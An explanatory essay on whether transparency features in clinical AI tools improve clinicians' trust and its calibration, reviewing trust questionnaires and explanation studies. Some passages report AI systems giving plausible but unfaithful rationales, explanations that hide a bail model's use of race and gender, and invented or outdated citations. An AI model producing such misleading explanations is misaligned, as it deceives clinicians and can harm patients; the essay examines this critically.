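# Does an AI Tool's Stated Transparency Improve Clinicians' Trust and Calibration? Measures and Pitfalls

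## What does it mean to say that transparency improves clinicians' trust?

Clinical decision-support tools are programs that offer a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation and leave the final decision to the clinician. Some mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and others answer typed questions. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes a chatbot of the second kind as covering more than 35 specialties. Many of these tools run on machine-learning models whose workings no user can follow step by step. Makers often respond with transparency, either by showing sources or reasons for an answer or by publishing how they built and tested the tool. They commonly say that this transparency helps clinicians trust the tool.

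A hospital doctor might ask an AI tool whether a patient with failing kidneys can stay on a blood thinner. The tool recommends a lower dose and links to the guideline and the trial behind the recommendation. Its maker calls it explainable and reports that users trust it more than tools without sources. The recommended dose may still be wrong, and the doctor has to decide whether to use it for this patient.

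Real announcements come close to this. EBSCO (2026), a company that sells clinical reference products, reported in April that 80% of 1,000 surveyed US clinicians trusted guidance from "evidence-based" AI tools, and it stressed that clinicians can check every recommendation against its source. But its definition of such tools combined links to sources with other appealing features, such as training only on peer-reviewed research and guidelines, so the 80% can't be attributed to the links. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the guidance was correct, so we can't tell whether 80% is too much trust, too little or about right.

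Beier (2026), in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, a marketing article for Elsevier's ClinicalKey AI, says that tracing an answer back to its source builds trust because clinicians can assess the answer critically instead of simply accepting it. Critical assessment is a sensible goal, but it should sometimes lead clinicians to reject an answer, and when it does, the feature has worked by lowering their trust in that answer.

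### Two kinds of transparency

Stated transparency here means any information a tool or its maker provides about how the tool works, how it was tested or why it gave an answer, even if that information is inaccurate or nobody reads it.

Model-level disclosure describes the tool as a whole. A data sheet for a chest X-ray tool, for example, might list the hospitals whose images were used to train it, give the share of diseased patients it detects, and include a warning that it performs badly on children. Regulators ask for some of this information. A case-level explanation concerns a single output. For example, a heat map might colour the part of a patient's X-ray that most influenced the finding "pneumonia". Similar past cases, written rationales and the links under the blood-thinner advice are also case-level explanations.

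AI experts and clinicians don't always want the same things from a transparent AI tool. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. Both groups valued heat maps and confidence levels. The AI experts put more weight on training data and the model's limitations, though some radiologists also asked what the tool was good and bad at. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a similar split among eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance they could act on, while the experts leaned towards technical characteristics and performance figures. Both are small interview studies of what people ask for, which may not be what helps them.

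An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems right to a person, and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed. A heat map centred on the lung will look plausible to a radiologist even if the model was responding to something at the edge of the film. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is.

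### Trust, reliance and what they should match

Much of the vocabulary for trust comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure could harm them. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a clinician means the extent to which the tool's advice changes or determines the decision.

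Trust affects reliance, but so do other things. In Lee and See's account, an operator may trust a machine but not use it, either for lack of time to engage it or because confidence in their own skill leads them to prefer manual control. The opposite could happen in a hospital if a junior doctor doubts a sepsis alert but acts on it because policy requires it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that research on explainable AI risks confusing trust with reliance. Some studies had treated how far people move towards advice, which is behaviour, as an objective measure of trust.

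Trust differs from trustworthiness and acceptance. Trustworthiness is whatever about the tool justifies trusting it, above all how often it is right for patients like the one at hand. Acceptance is willingness to use a tool, or actual use of it, and a clinician can accept a tool that is often wrong.

Some philosophers object that we can rely on a bridge but trust only a colleague, because only a colleague can make a commitment and break it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* attributes to Hatherley the conclusion that algorithms can be reliable but never trustworthy. It also describes a reply from Ferrario and colleagues, who define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while monitoring and controlling it less. This definition allows for trust in algorithms, but it complicates the marketing claim that transparency improves trust, because a doctor who opens every link before acting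 shows little trust in this sense.

Lee and See argued that trust in automation should match its capability, and their first design recommendation was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust that exceeds what the automation can do leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, and here they cited operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

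The behavioural counterpart is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right, or better than one's own judgment, and not following it otherwise. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found that researchers still disagree on how to measure it. They also point out that people who always follow a highly accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it, so good results alone don't show that people can tell good advice from bad.

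### Three things called calibration

"Calibration" turns up in this literature with three meanings, and a tool can do well on one while its users do badly on another.

Calibration of the model's probabilities is a statistical property that doesn't depend on clinicians' opinions. If a tool gives a 90% probability of pneumonia to 100 patients, about 90 of them should have it. Clinicians still have to interpret the numbers correctly, and one AI expert in the Thai interviews cautioned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map marks the right place.

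Trust calibration is the match between a clinician's trust in a tool and how often the tool is right. Trust can match accuracy overall but not in individual cases. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. One radiologist rates every output as 80% likely to be right, while a colleague rates the right outputs at 95% and the wrong ones at 20%. Both average 80%, so both are perfectly calibrated overall, but only the colleague can tell which outputs to reject. This ability is called discrimination. It is closely related to what Lee and See called resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes different levels of capability.

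Confidence calibration compares clinicians' confidence in their own decisions with how often those decisions are right. A doctor who feels 90% sure should be right nine times in ten. This matters because self-confidence affects reliance on the tool. In the studies Lee and See reviewed, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system leaned towards manual control. An explanation can also change a clinician's confidence directly. One Thai radiologist said that seeing the areas the AI marked as suspicious boosted his confidence, which is a hazard unless his readings improved to match. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, notes that some kinds of explanation worsen trust calibration by generating false confidence.

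Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration makes sense only where there is a known right answer and the goals and options are fixed. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow was a tumour, but whether a frail patient should have the operation depends partly on what the patient wants, and the patient may work that out only while deciding. The objection seems right to me for choices of that sort, but calibration still makes sense for a great deal of diagnostic work, where the tool's answer can be checked later.

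### From disclosure to better care

For transparency to help patients in the way makers suggest, several things have to happen in order. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents an early version of this sequence as a hypothesis, with a class of measures for each part. In this version, good, satisfying explanations give users a sound mental model of the system (a working understanding of what it does), which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. The chain below extends the sequence at both ends for clinical use.

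| What has to happen | What tests it |
|---|---|
| The tool or its maker shows the information | Inspection of the screen and the published documents |
| The clinician reads it | Click logs, viewing times, eye tracking |
| The clinician understands it | Questions with right answers; predicting what the tool will do in a new case |
| The clinician's beliefs about the tool change | Trust questionnaires; ratings of how likely each output is to be right |
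| Decisions change in the right cases | Reliance, counted separately for right and wrong advice |
| Patients get better care | Complications, deaths, delays, needless treatment |

Any of these steps can fail. Clinicians may not read the sources, for example. According to EBSCO's announcement, clinicians can verify every recommendation, and 75% of them save at least four minutes per patient encounter with such tools. Links may well speed up checking, but a doctor who opened every source would presumably save less time, and the survey results EBSCO announced don't show how many doctors open every source.

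Understanding is easy to confuse with the feeling of understanding. Hoffman and colleagues say that their satisfaction scale measures the feeling. They considered including an item on whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool, but someone who judges badly could sincerely agree with that.

People's trust in a tool can change without their learning anything about it. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of experiments, reports a study by Eiband and colleagues that found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebo ones, which look like explanations but carry no useful information. If an empty explanation can produce about as much trust as a real one, higher trust is poor evidence that users learned anything about the tool.

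Most of the clinical evidence falls in the middle of the table. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and some used both. Only six used calibration metrics. There is also little evidence on the last step. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions, four defined success by patients' clinical outcomes. Strong and colleagues note that improved detection changes little if staffing or access to treatment stays the same, so a better decision may not benefit the patient.

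### Why more trust may be no improvement

More trust is good only if there was too little to begin with. Most participants in the Thai interviews thought there was too little, and one AI expert attributed this to doctors' caution. They may be right, but this is the impression of 21 people, 10 of whom develop such systems. Another AI expert said uptake is low because doctors turn down tools that add steps. If that is the main obstacle, giving doctors extra information to read could make it worse.

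Surveys can make the case for transparency look stronger than it is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports an acute-care survey in which 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, which may be true. But the 79% figure measures what respondents believe increases trust, and doesn't establish whether that trust would be deserved.

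Average trust and reliance can rise whether a doctor's decisions get better or worse. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is correct for 80 of them. Before the maker adds explanations, a doctor follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, making 75 correct decisions (60 followed and 15 rejected). Afterwards, the doctor reports more trust and follows 80 recommendations instead of 65. If the doctor follows 75 right recommendations and the same 5 wrong ones, correct decisions rise to 90. If the doctor follows 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, correct decisions fall to 68. The trust rating and the total number of recommendations followed could be identical in both cases.

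A fall in trust can also be a good result. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Kastner and colleagues discuss what they call the explainability-trust hypothesis, the common assumption that explaining a system makes people trust it more. Experiments have given mixed results, and Kastner and colleagues suggest one reason is that an explanation may expose a problem the user would otherwise have missed. If the blood-thinner doctor opens the link, finds that the trial excluded patients with kidney failure and sets the recommendation aside, the link has served its purpose. But a survey that counts only rising trust as success would record this as a failure.

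## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with questionnaires; *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications do so. A typical item is a statement such as "I am confident in the system", which the respondent rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The researcher then averages the ratings into a score. If trust is an attitude, asking people about it is a sensible way to measure it. But the statements vary a good deal between questionnaires, so two scales with "trust" in their names can measure rather different things.

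### The main trust scales

The most widely used scale first appeared in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and then in a journal in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues identified groups of words that people link with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from them. Five express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("The system is dependable"). Jian and colleagues saw distrust as the low end of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, turning a 2 into a 6 on the 7-point scale, and average all 12. Others average the trust and distrust ratings separately.

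Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, but their finished trust scale consists of whole statements. It is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication.

Hoffman and colleagues put together an eight-item trust scale for explainable AI, with each item rated from 1 to 5. It shares some content with the Jian scale, including an item on being wary of the tool, and adds items on the tool's predictability, its speed and whether the user likes it.

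The Jian scale's twelve items are a lot to answer in the middle of a task. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) cut the scale to three statements, about feeling confident in the AI, finding it reliable and being able to trust it, and dropped all the distrust items. They chose these three partly because they correlated strongly with people's stated intention to follow the AI. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

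TrAAIT is the main scale made for clinicians. Stevens and Stetson (2023) describe it in *Theory of trust and acceptance of artificial intelligence technology (TrAAIT)*. It has 20 items, rated from 1 to 5, and is designed to take about five minutes. They trace trust to the beliefs that a tool provides credible information, is valuable and is reliable. The scale also covers willingness to adopt the tool. They developed it with 93 clinicians who used an AI communication app, then validated it with 73 who used speech-to-text software for writing notes. The scale still needs testing on diagnostic tools, because doctors can immediately spot a mistyped word on the screen but not a missed tumour.

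Other new scales are for patients and the public. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, built a 16-item scale for lay users around a medical example. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, built a ten-item scale and a four-item short form about a single piece of advice instead of a whole tool. They had a language model draft 60 items, filtered these by computer, had ten experts remove the irrelevant ones, and tested the rest on 385 people in the UK.

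### What the items are about

Acceptance scales have a different purpose from trust scales. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s, uses how useful and easy to use people find a technology to predict whether they will use it. A later model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), adds social pressure and practical support. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* treats acceptance as perceived usefulness, ease of use, attitude and intention, and trust as a separate construct.

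Two more scales concern explanations. Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale covers whether an explanation feels satisfying, detailed and complete. The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, has ten statements about how well an explanation helps the user understand causes. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

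In practice the categories overlap. For example, the eight-item trust scale that nurses completed for *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* includes a statement about what they would do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected the wording of questions from 82 user studies, and some of the examples below come from its appendix.

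| What the item is about | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | "The AI assistant is reliable" | Three-item trust scale, McGrath and colleagues |
| The tool's motives | "The system is deceptive" | Trust scale, Jian and colleagues |
| Liking | "I like using the system for decision making" | Trust scale, Hoffman and colleagues |
| Intention | "I would rely on AI without hesitation" | Trust scale for nurses, *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* |
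| Usefulness | "Using the system enhances the effectiveness of managing risks of my patients" | A study reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |
| Feeling of understanding | "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" | System Causability Scale |
| Satisfaction | "In general, I am satisfied with the explanations provided by the system" | A study reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |

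Four of these examples come from trust scales, but only the one about reliability is close to a prediction that could turn out right or wrong. Even that rating has no unit, so nobody can say whether a well-informed clinician should give a tool that is right in 81% of cases a 5 or a 6 out of 7 for reliability. A researcher can therefore compare the score with other scores on the same scale, but not with the tool's accuracy.

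Mixing liking for a tool with expected accuracy in one trust score affects claims about transparency. A clinician who enjoys a tool's new explanation screen can score higher on Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale without expecting the tool to be right more often. Ease of use may have a similar effect. In *How physicians embrace AI*, it affected physicians' trust more than any other factor studied.

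Some trust scales also give higher scores to clinicians who overtrust a tool than to those whose trust is well calibrated. To get full marks on the item "I would rely on AI without hesitation," a nurse must endorse something no nurse should do with a fallible tool. Both the Jian scale and Hoffman and colleagues' scale count wariness as a lack of trust, but a careful clinician ought to be somewhat wary of a tool that is wrong one time in five.

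The System Causability Scale has a similar problem. Doctors can agree with the item "I did not need more references in the explanations" either because they checked the sources and found them sufficient or because they never look at sources. None of the ten items is about whether the tool's output was correct.

Kopka and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that most scales measure perceived trustworthiness, meaning beliefs about the system's qualities, when they should measure the user's own state of trust. Their scale therefore has items such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Such items are reasonable for predicting who will follow advice. They are less helpful for studying calibration, because a feeling of comfort, unlike a belief about the tool's reliability, can't be accurate or inaccurate.

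### How good is the evidence for the scales?

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual index, Cronbach's alpha, normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when people who agree with one item also agree with the others. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Trust scales score very high on Cronbach's alpha. McGrath and colleagues found values of 0.94 to 0.95 for the full Jian scale and 0.97 for their three items. But high values are fairly easy to get. Under the formula for alpha, twelve items with a middling average correlation of 0.5 already reach 0.92, and three near-synonyms like "confident", "reliable" and "can trust" are bound to correlate closely. We also can't tell from alpha what the items have in common, which might be trust or a general liking for the tool.

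Factor structure is whether the items form one group or several, and it is a problem for the Jian scale. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the US two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other badly. Participants filled in the scale after each one. The researchers compared a model in which all 12 items reflect one underlying attitude with a model that separates trust from distrust.

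The single-attitude model fitted poorly. Its CFI, a measure of fit that should be at least 0.95, was 0.887, compared with 0.952 for the model with separate trust and distrust. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 to 0.103, so even the better model missed one of the usual targets. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of the correlation of about −0.95 that had persuaded Jian and colleagues that the two were opposites.

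Researchers still disagree on whether to combine the items into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against it. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items but went on averaging all 12, partly because alpha was high. That is a weak reason, since two distinct groups of items can easily produce a high alpha. Their better argument is that people sometimes skim or misread negative statements, which can make the negative items cluster together whatever they are about. Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could explain their result too. Kopka and colleagues' scale also fits two factors better than one, but its distrust items are all negative in tone, so it can't show whether the second factor reflects distrust or wording.

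Reporting both trust and distrust scores is still safer, because it takes no extra effort and a single average can hide very different answers. A doctor with no opinion who circles 4 for everything gets an overall score of 4.0 on the Jian scale. A doctor who circles 6 for every trust item and every distrust item gets 4.3. Scharowski and colleagues consider this second, seemingly contradictory pattern perhaps the best state to be in, and give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references.

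A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One test is to vary how good an AI system is and see whether trust scores rise and fall with it. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. For the medical app, the good version scored 1.9 standard deviations higher on the Jian scale than the bad one, a very large gap. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one.

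These results are only partly reassuring. The bad chatbot told people that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000, so even a poor scale should detect the difference. A hospital is more likely to be choosing between tools that are right 80% and 85% of the time, and neither experiment shows that trust scores would detect that difference. The participants were also members of the public who watched or read about an AI system, whereas clinicians would be using one on patients.

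*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original Jian scale skews answers towards the positive end. An average of 5 out of 7 therefore doesn't establish that clinicians trust a tool in absolute terms. Comparing two groups on the same scale is safer if the skew affects both equally, but scores already near the top leave little room to detect an improvement.

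Trust scales made for machinery may not suit AI. Kopka and colleagues doubt that people can meaningfully answer whether a source of health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner". They may be dismissing this question too quickly, since a chatbot that invents a reference comes closer to deceiving its user than a faulty autopilot does. They argue more convincingly that trust in a self-driving car and trust in medical advice involve different risks, so a scale with the same questions for both will miss some of them. In their own test, scores on their trust items were somewhat more closely related to whether people took the AI's advice than scores on the Jian scale were, although the margins of error overlapped.

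Researchers often try to solve the problem by rewording old items. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this. The scale held up reasonably well when Scharowski and colleagues changed "the system" to "the AI". But *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns in its abstract that altering parts of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity, and that few researchers retest a scale after changing it.

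### Home-made questions in healthcare studies

Many healthcare studies use no established trust scale. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, about 30 measured trust, 20 of them with closed questions such as ratings or yes-or-no answers. In most studies in the review, the researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused a question from an earlier study. The review's appendix lists closed trust questions from 17 studies, 13 of which have only one entry. Some entries are summaries that could cover several questions, so the number of studies that asked only one closed trust question is uncertain.

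The questions are often as simple as "What is your trust level in this AI model?" or "Do you trust the AI assistance?" One clinician might take the second question to be about accuracy and another about data privacy, and researchers can't tell which from a single item. Results are also hard to compare across studies. If one study finds high trust in a heat map and another finds low trust in a written rationale, the difference may come from the questions used.

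Some home-made items are worse because they assume the claim they should be testing. Examples from the review include "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions" and "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A clinician who trusts the system because a colleague recommended it can't answer the second item accurately. Agreement shows that clinicians believe explanations raised their trust, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. To test whether explanations raise trust, a researcher would need to give the same neutral items to clinicians who receive explanations and clinicians who don't.

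Many samples were also too small to check the structure of a new questionnaire. Half of the purely quantitative studies in the review had 16 participants or fewer, and Kopka and colleagues cite a minimum of about 300 for this purpose.

Understanding, the most commonly studied property in the review, was also often measured only by self-report, in 17 of 33 studies. Only two studies used questionnaires to elicit and test users' mental models. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so self-ratings are likely to make the explanations seem more effective than they are.

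### One rating per session or one per case?

Even a perfect trust scale can't show which suggestions clinicians trusted if they fill it in only after a set of cases. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast images in sets of ten and complete a survey after each set. The AI offered more explanation in each new set. It was 81% accurate, so a typical set would contain about two wrong suggestions. A single rating of all ten can't show whether the clinician doubted those two or two of the right ones. The two radiologists in the earlier example, who both averaged 80%, would look the same on such a survey.

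A single rating can also hide how trust varies with the type of patient. In the acute-care survey in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of the 57 respondents said they trusted AI for stable patients on ordinary wards, but only 44% said they trusted it for critically ill patients.

Researchers can instead ask clinicians one short question after every case, such as "How likely is this output to be correct, from 0 to 100%?" They can then compare each answer with whether the output was correct, and see whether ratings drop when the tool is wrong. Repeated ratings also show how trust changes over time, for example whether it recovers after an obvious mistake. Using a percentage also means researchers don't have to decide what a score of 5 out of 7 means.

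With a single item, researchers cannot calculate alpha or separate trust from distrust, and Scharowski and colleagues consider single items a poor way to measure anything as complex as trust. This objection is weaker when the item asks about one output, because the chance that a particular diagnosis is right is a much narrower concept than trust in general. Random errors also tend to average out over many cases, but repetition does not fix an ambiguous question.

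More seriously, asking people about their trust can change their answers. McGrath and colleagues note that filling in a 12-item scale interrupts people's work with the AI and may influence it. A single question interrupts less, but a doctor who has to rate every output may examine each one more closely than on a normal shift. If so, the doctor's calibration will look better in the study than it would in practice.

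### What questionnaires are good for

Trust questionnaires are most useful for finding out whether clinicians are likely to reject a tool, and why. *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists’ acceptance* found no direct path from doctors' general attitude towards AI to their acceptance of particular applications. Acceptance depended instead on trust in those applications and on beliefs about AI. A hospital that asks staff only about their general attitude to AI could therefore miss strong resistance to the product it plans to buy.

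Distrust items are especially helpful here, so their absence from McGrath and colleagues' short scale is a drawback. In the acute-care survey, strong distrust rose from 2% of respondents for stable ward patients to 12% for the critically ill. With 57 respondents, 12% is only about seven people, but if they run the intensive care unit, they may be able to keep a tool from being used there.

The hospital would then need to check whether those doctors are right. If the tool makes more mistakes with critically ill patients, their distrust is a reason to fix the tool or keep it off the unit. If the tool is just as accurate with these patients, better information about its results might reduce the distrust, and the hospital could repeat the questionnaire afterwards to check.

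## What raises clinicians' trust ratings, and is a higher rating evidence of a better tool?

Explanations often raise clinicians' trust ratings, but less reliably than makers suggest. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies of how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five found that explanations raised trust, two found that they could raise or lower it depending on the explanation, and three found no effect, although the review's main text counts one of these three as inconclusive. None found that explanations only lowered trust.

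The risk of bias was moderate or moderate to high in all ten studies, and some of the positive results are weak. One of the five positive studies had only ten physicians. Another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. In the largest, 295 physicians in Taiwan reported whether explanations increased their trust. In a study of pathology specialists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Like the home-made items in the previous section, these questions measure what clinicians believe about their own trust.

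Interviewers can make the same mistake. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of an AI tool for planning nurses' shifts, the moderator asked one participant whether the explanations had helped improve trust. The participant answered "Yes", and the paper treats the answer as direct confirmation.

In two studies reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, clinicians' trust did not track their performance. In one of them, Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians AI advice on X-rays, with or without marks on the image to explain it. The marks had little or no effect on trust, but physicians who weren't radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with them. That result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and the study's title limits the benefit to correct advice. Judging the marks by trust ratings alone would have missed this possible benefit.

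Naiseh and colleagues found roughly the reverse among 41 clinicians who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions. The clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them spot the incorrect ones. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

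None of the ten studies assessed how much trust would have been appropriate, so we cannot tell whether the five increases in trust were improvements.

### Fact-checks, source links and familiar screens

The search for the 2024 review ended in March 2023, and many newer studies concern tools built on large language models. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher trust score from a randomised trial. Atomic fact-checking breaks a treatment recommendation into separate claims and links each one to a guideline document. For the blood-thinner advice, one claim might be that the patient's kidney function is below a certain level, and another that the guideline recommends a lower dose for such patients.

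The trial collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians, an average of 21 each. The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect on ratings was large, at 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional kinds of transparency.

The trial's abstract reports only trust. It has no information on whether any recommendations were wrong or on treatment decisions, so the headline figures could fit very different outcomes. If, for example, 20% of the recommendations were wrong and 66.5% of all ratings expressed trust, clinicians might have trusted 80.5% of the right recommendations and 10.5% of the wrong ones, which would be an excellent result. Or they might have trusted 66.5% of both, which would mean they couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

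If every recommendation was right, the increase is good news, because 26.9% was far too low. But such a trial couldn't show how fact-checking affects trust when the tool makes a mistake. Fact-checking may not help with some mistakes, because a recommendation can be wrong even when every claim in it matches its guideline. For example, it may fail to account for another drug the patient takes.

Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot they had built. UroBot puts references in its answers and shows previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed the two chatbots over ten rounds of cancer cases and consistently preferred UroBot for accuracy, trust and ease of verifying sources.

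The paper's title credits source attribution with the gain in trust, but the chatbots differed in other ways. UroBot scored 73% for the correctness of its recommendations and ChatGPT 50%, and a more accurate chatbot deserves more trust with or without links. The urologists also assessed correctness themselves, so the visible sources may have made UroBot's answers look more correct than they were. Researchers would have to show the same answers with and without links to isolate the links' effect.

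The urologists had good reasons to prefer UroBot to ChatGPT. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% gave no specific section. But the urologists could still have trusted UroBot too much. About a quarter of its recommendations fell short on correctness, and an overall preference doesn't show whether the urologists trusted those recommendations less.

Some things that raise trust have little to do with whether the tool is right. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) had 275 Spanish health professionals rate 16 written scenarios that varied eight features of a clinical AI tool and its use. A familiar interface, agreement within the team and explainability had large effects on trust, with coefficients of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.10 for the tool's stated accuracy.

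This may be less damning than it looks, because the size of an accuracy effect depends on which accuracies the scenarios compared, and the abstract doesn't give them. Clinicians should hardly respond to a rise from 90% to 92%, but they should respond to one from 60% to 95%. They may also have good reason to discount an accuracy figure if they don't know who produced it or on which patients. Agreement within the team is evidence about the tool if colleagues have used it for a year and seen its mistakes.

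A familiar interface is harder to defend as a reason for higher trust. Familiarity may help a doctor avoid pressing the wrong button, but it is almost no evidence that a diagnosis is correct. If the Spanish result holds up in practice, a maker could raise trust ratings by copying the look of the hospital's existing records system.

*Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, reports a questionnaire in which 41 health professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in trust. This differs from the Spanish study's result but doesn't contradict it, since people can care a lot about validation even if a number in a scenario doesn't change their trust.

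### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A plausible written rationale can raise trust in a wrong answer. Suppose a 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. A tool diagnoses a heart attack and gives three reasons: he smokes, his heart tracing is abnormal and a blood test shows damage to the heart muscle. All three facts are true and typical of a heart attack. But he has a tear in the wall of his aorta, which can produce the same test results, and the blood thinners that doctors use for heart attacks could kill him.

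The rationale is plausible, but it may not be faithful. The model may have weighed the heart tracing and the blood test and reached the wrong conclusion, or it may have taken the diagnosis from a guess in the referral letter and generated reasons to fit. A researcher could check by deleting the guess or swapping the blood result for a normal one, then rerunning the model. If the diagnosis changes with the letter but not with the blood result, the rationale is unfaithful. The doctor in the emergency department can't tell which happened, because the text on the screen is the same either way.

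If the model did copy the guess, a faithful explanation would have included that. Most doctors would then have given the diagnosis little weight, and the tool would have received a lower trust rating even though its explanation was more useful. But a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the model did rely on the heart tracing and the blood test, its rationale is faithful, but its diagnosis is still wrong because the patient has a torn aorta.

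Researchers noticed the problem before language models became common, in experiments that were not about clinicians. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues ran the experiment with placebo explanations described earlier. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani studied misleading explanations of a bail model. The explanations closely matched the model's outputs but left out its use of race and gender, and they could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise have had reason to reject.

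Language models can write a fluent rationale, with references, for almost any answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which citations raised people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. Those people weren't experts, and doctors may be less easily swayed.

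A higher trust rating may not be evidence of a better tool. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written abstracts persuaded acute-care physicians to act on fabricated claims. NEJM Clinician summarises another trial, in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions.

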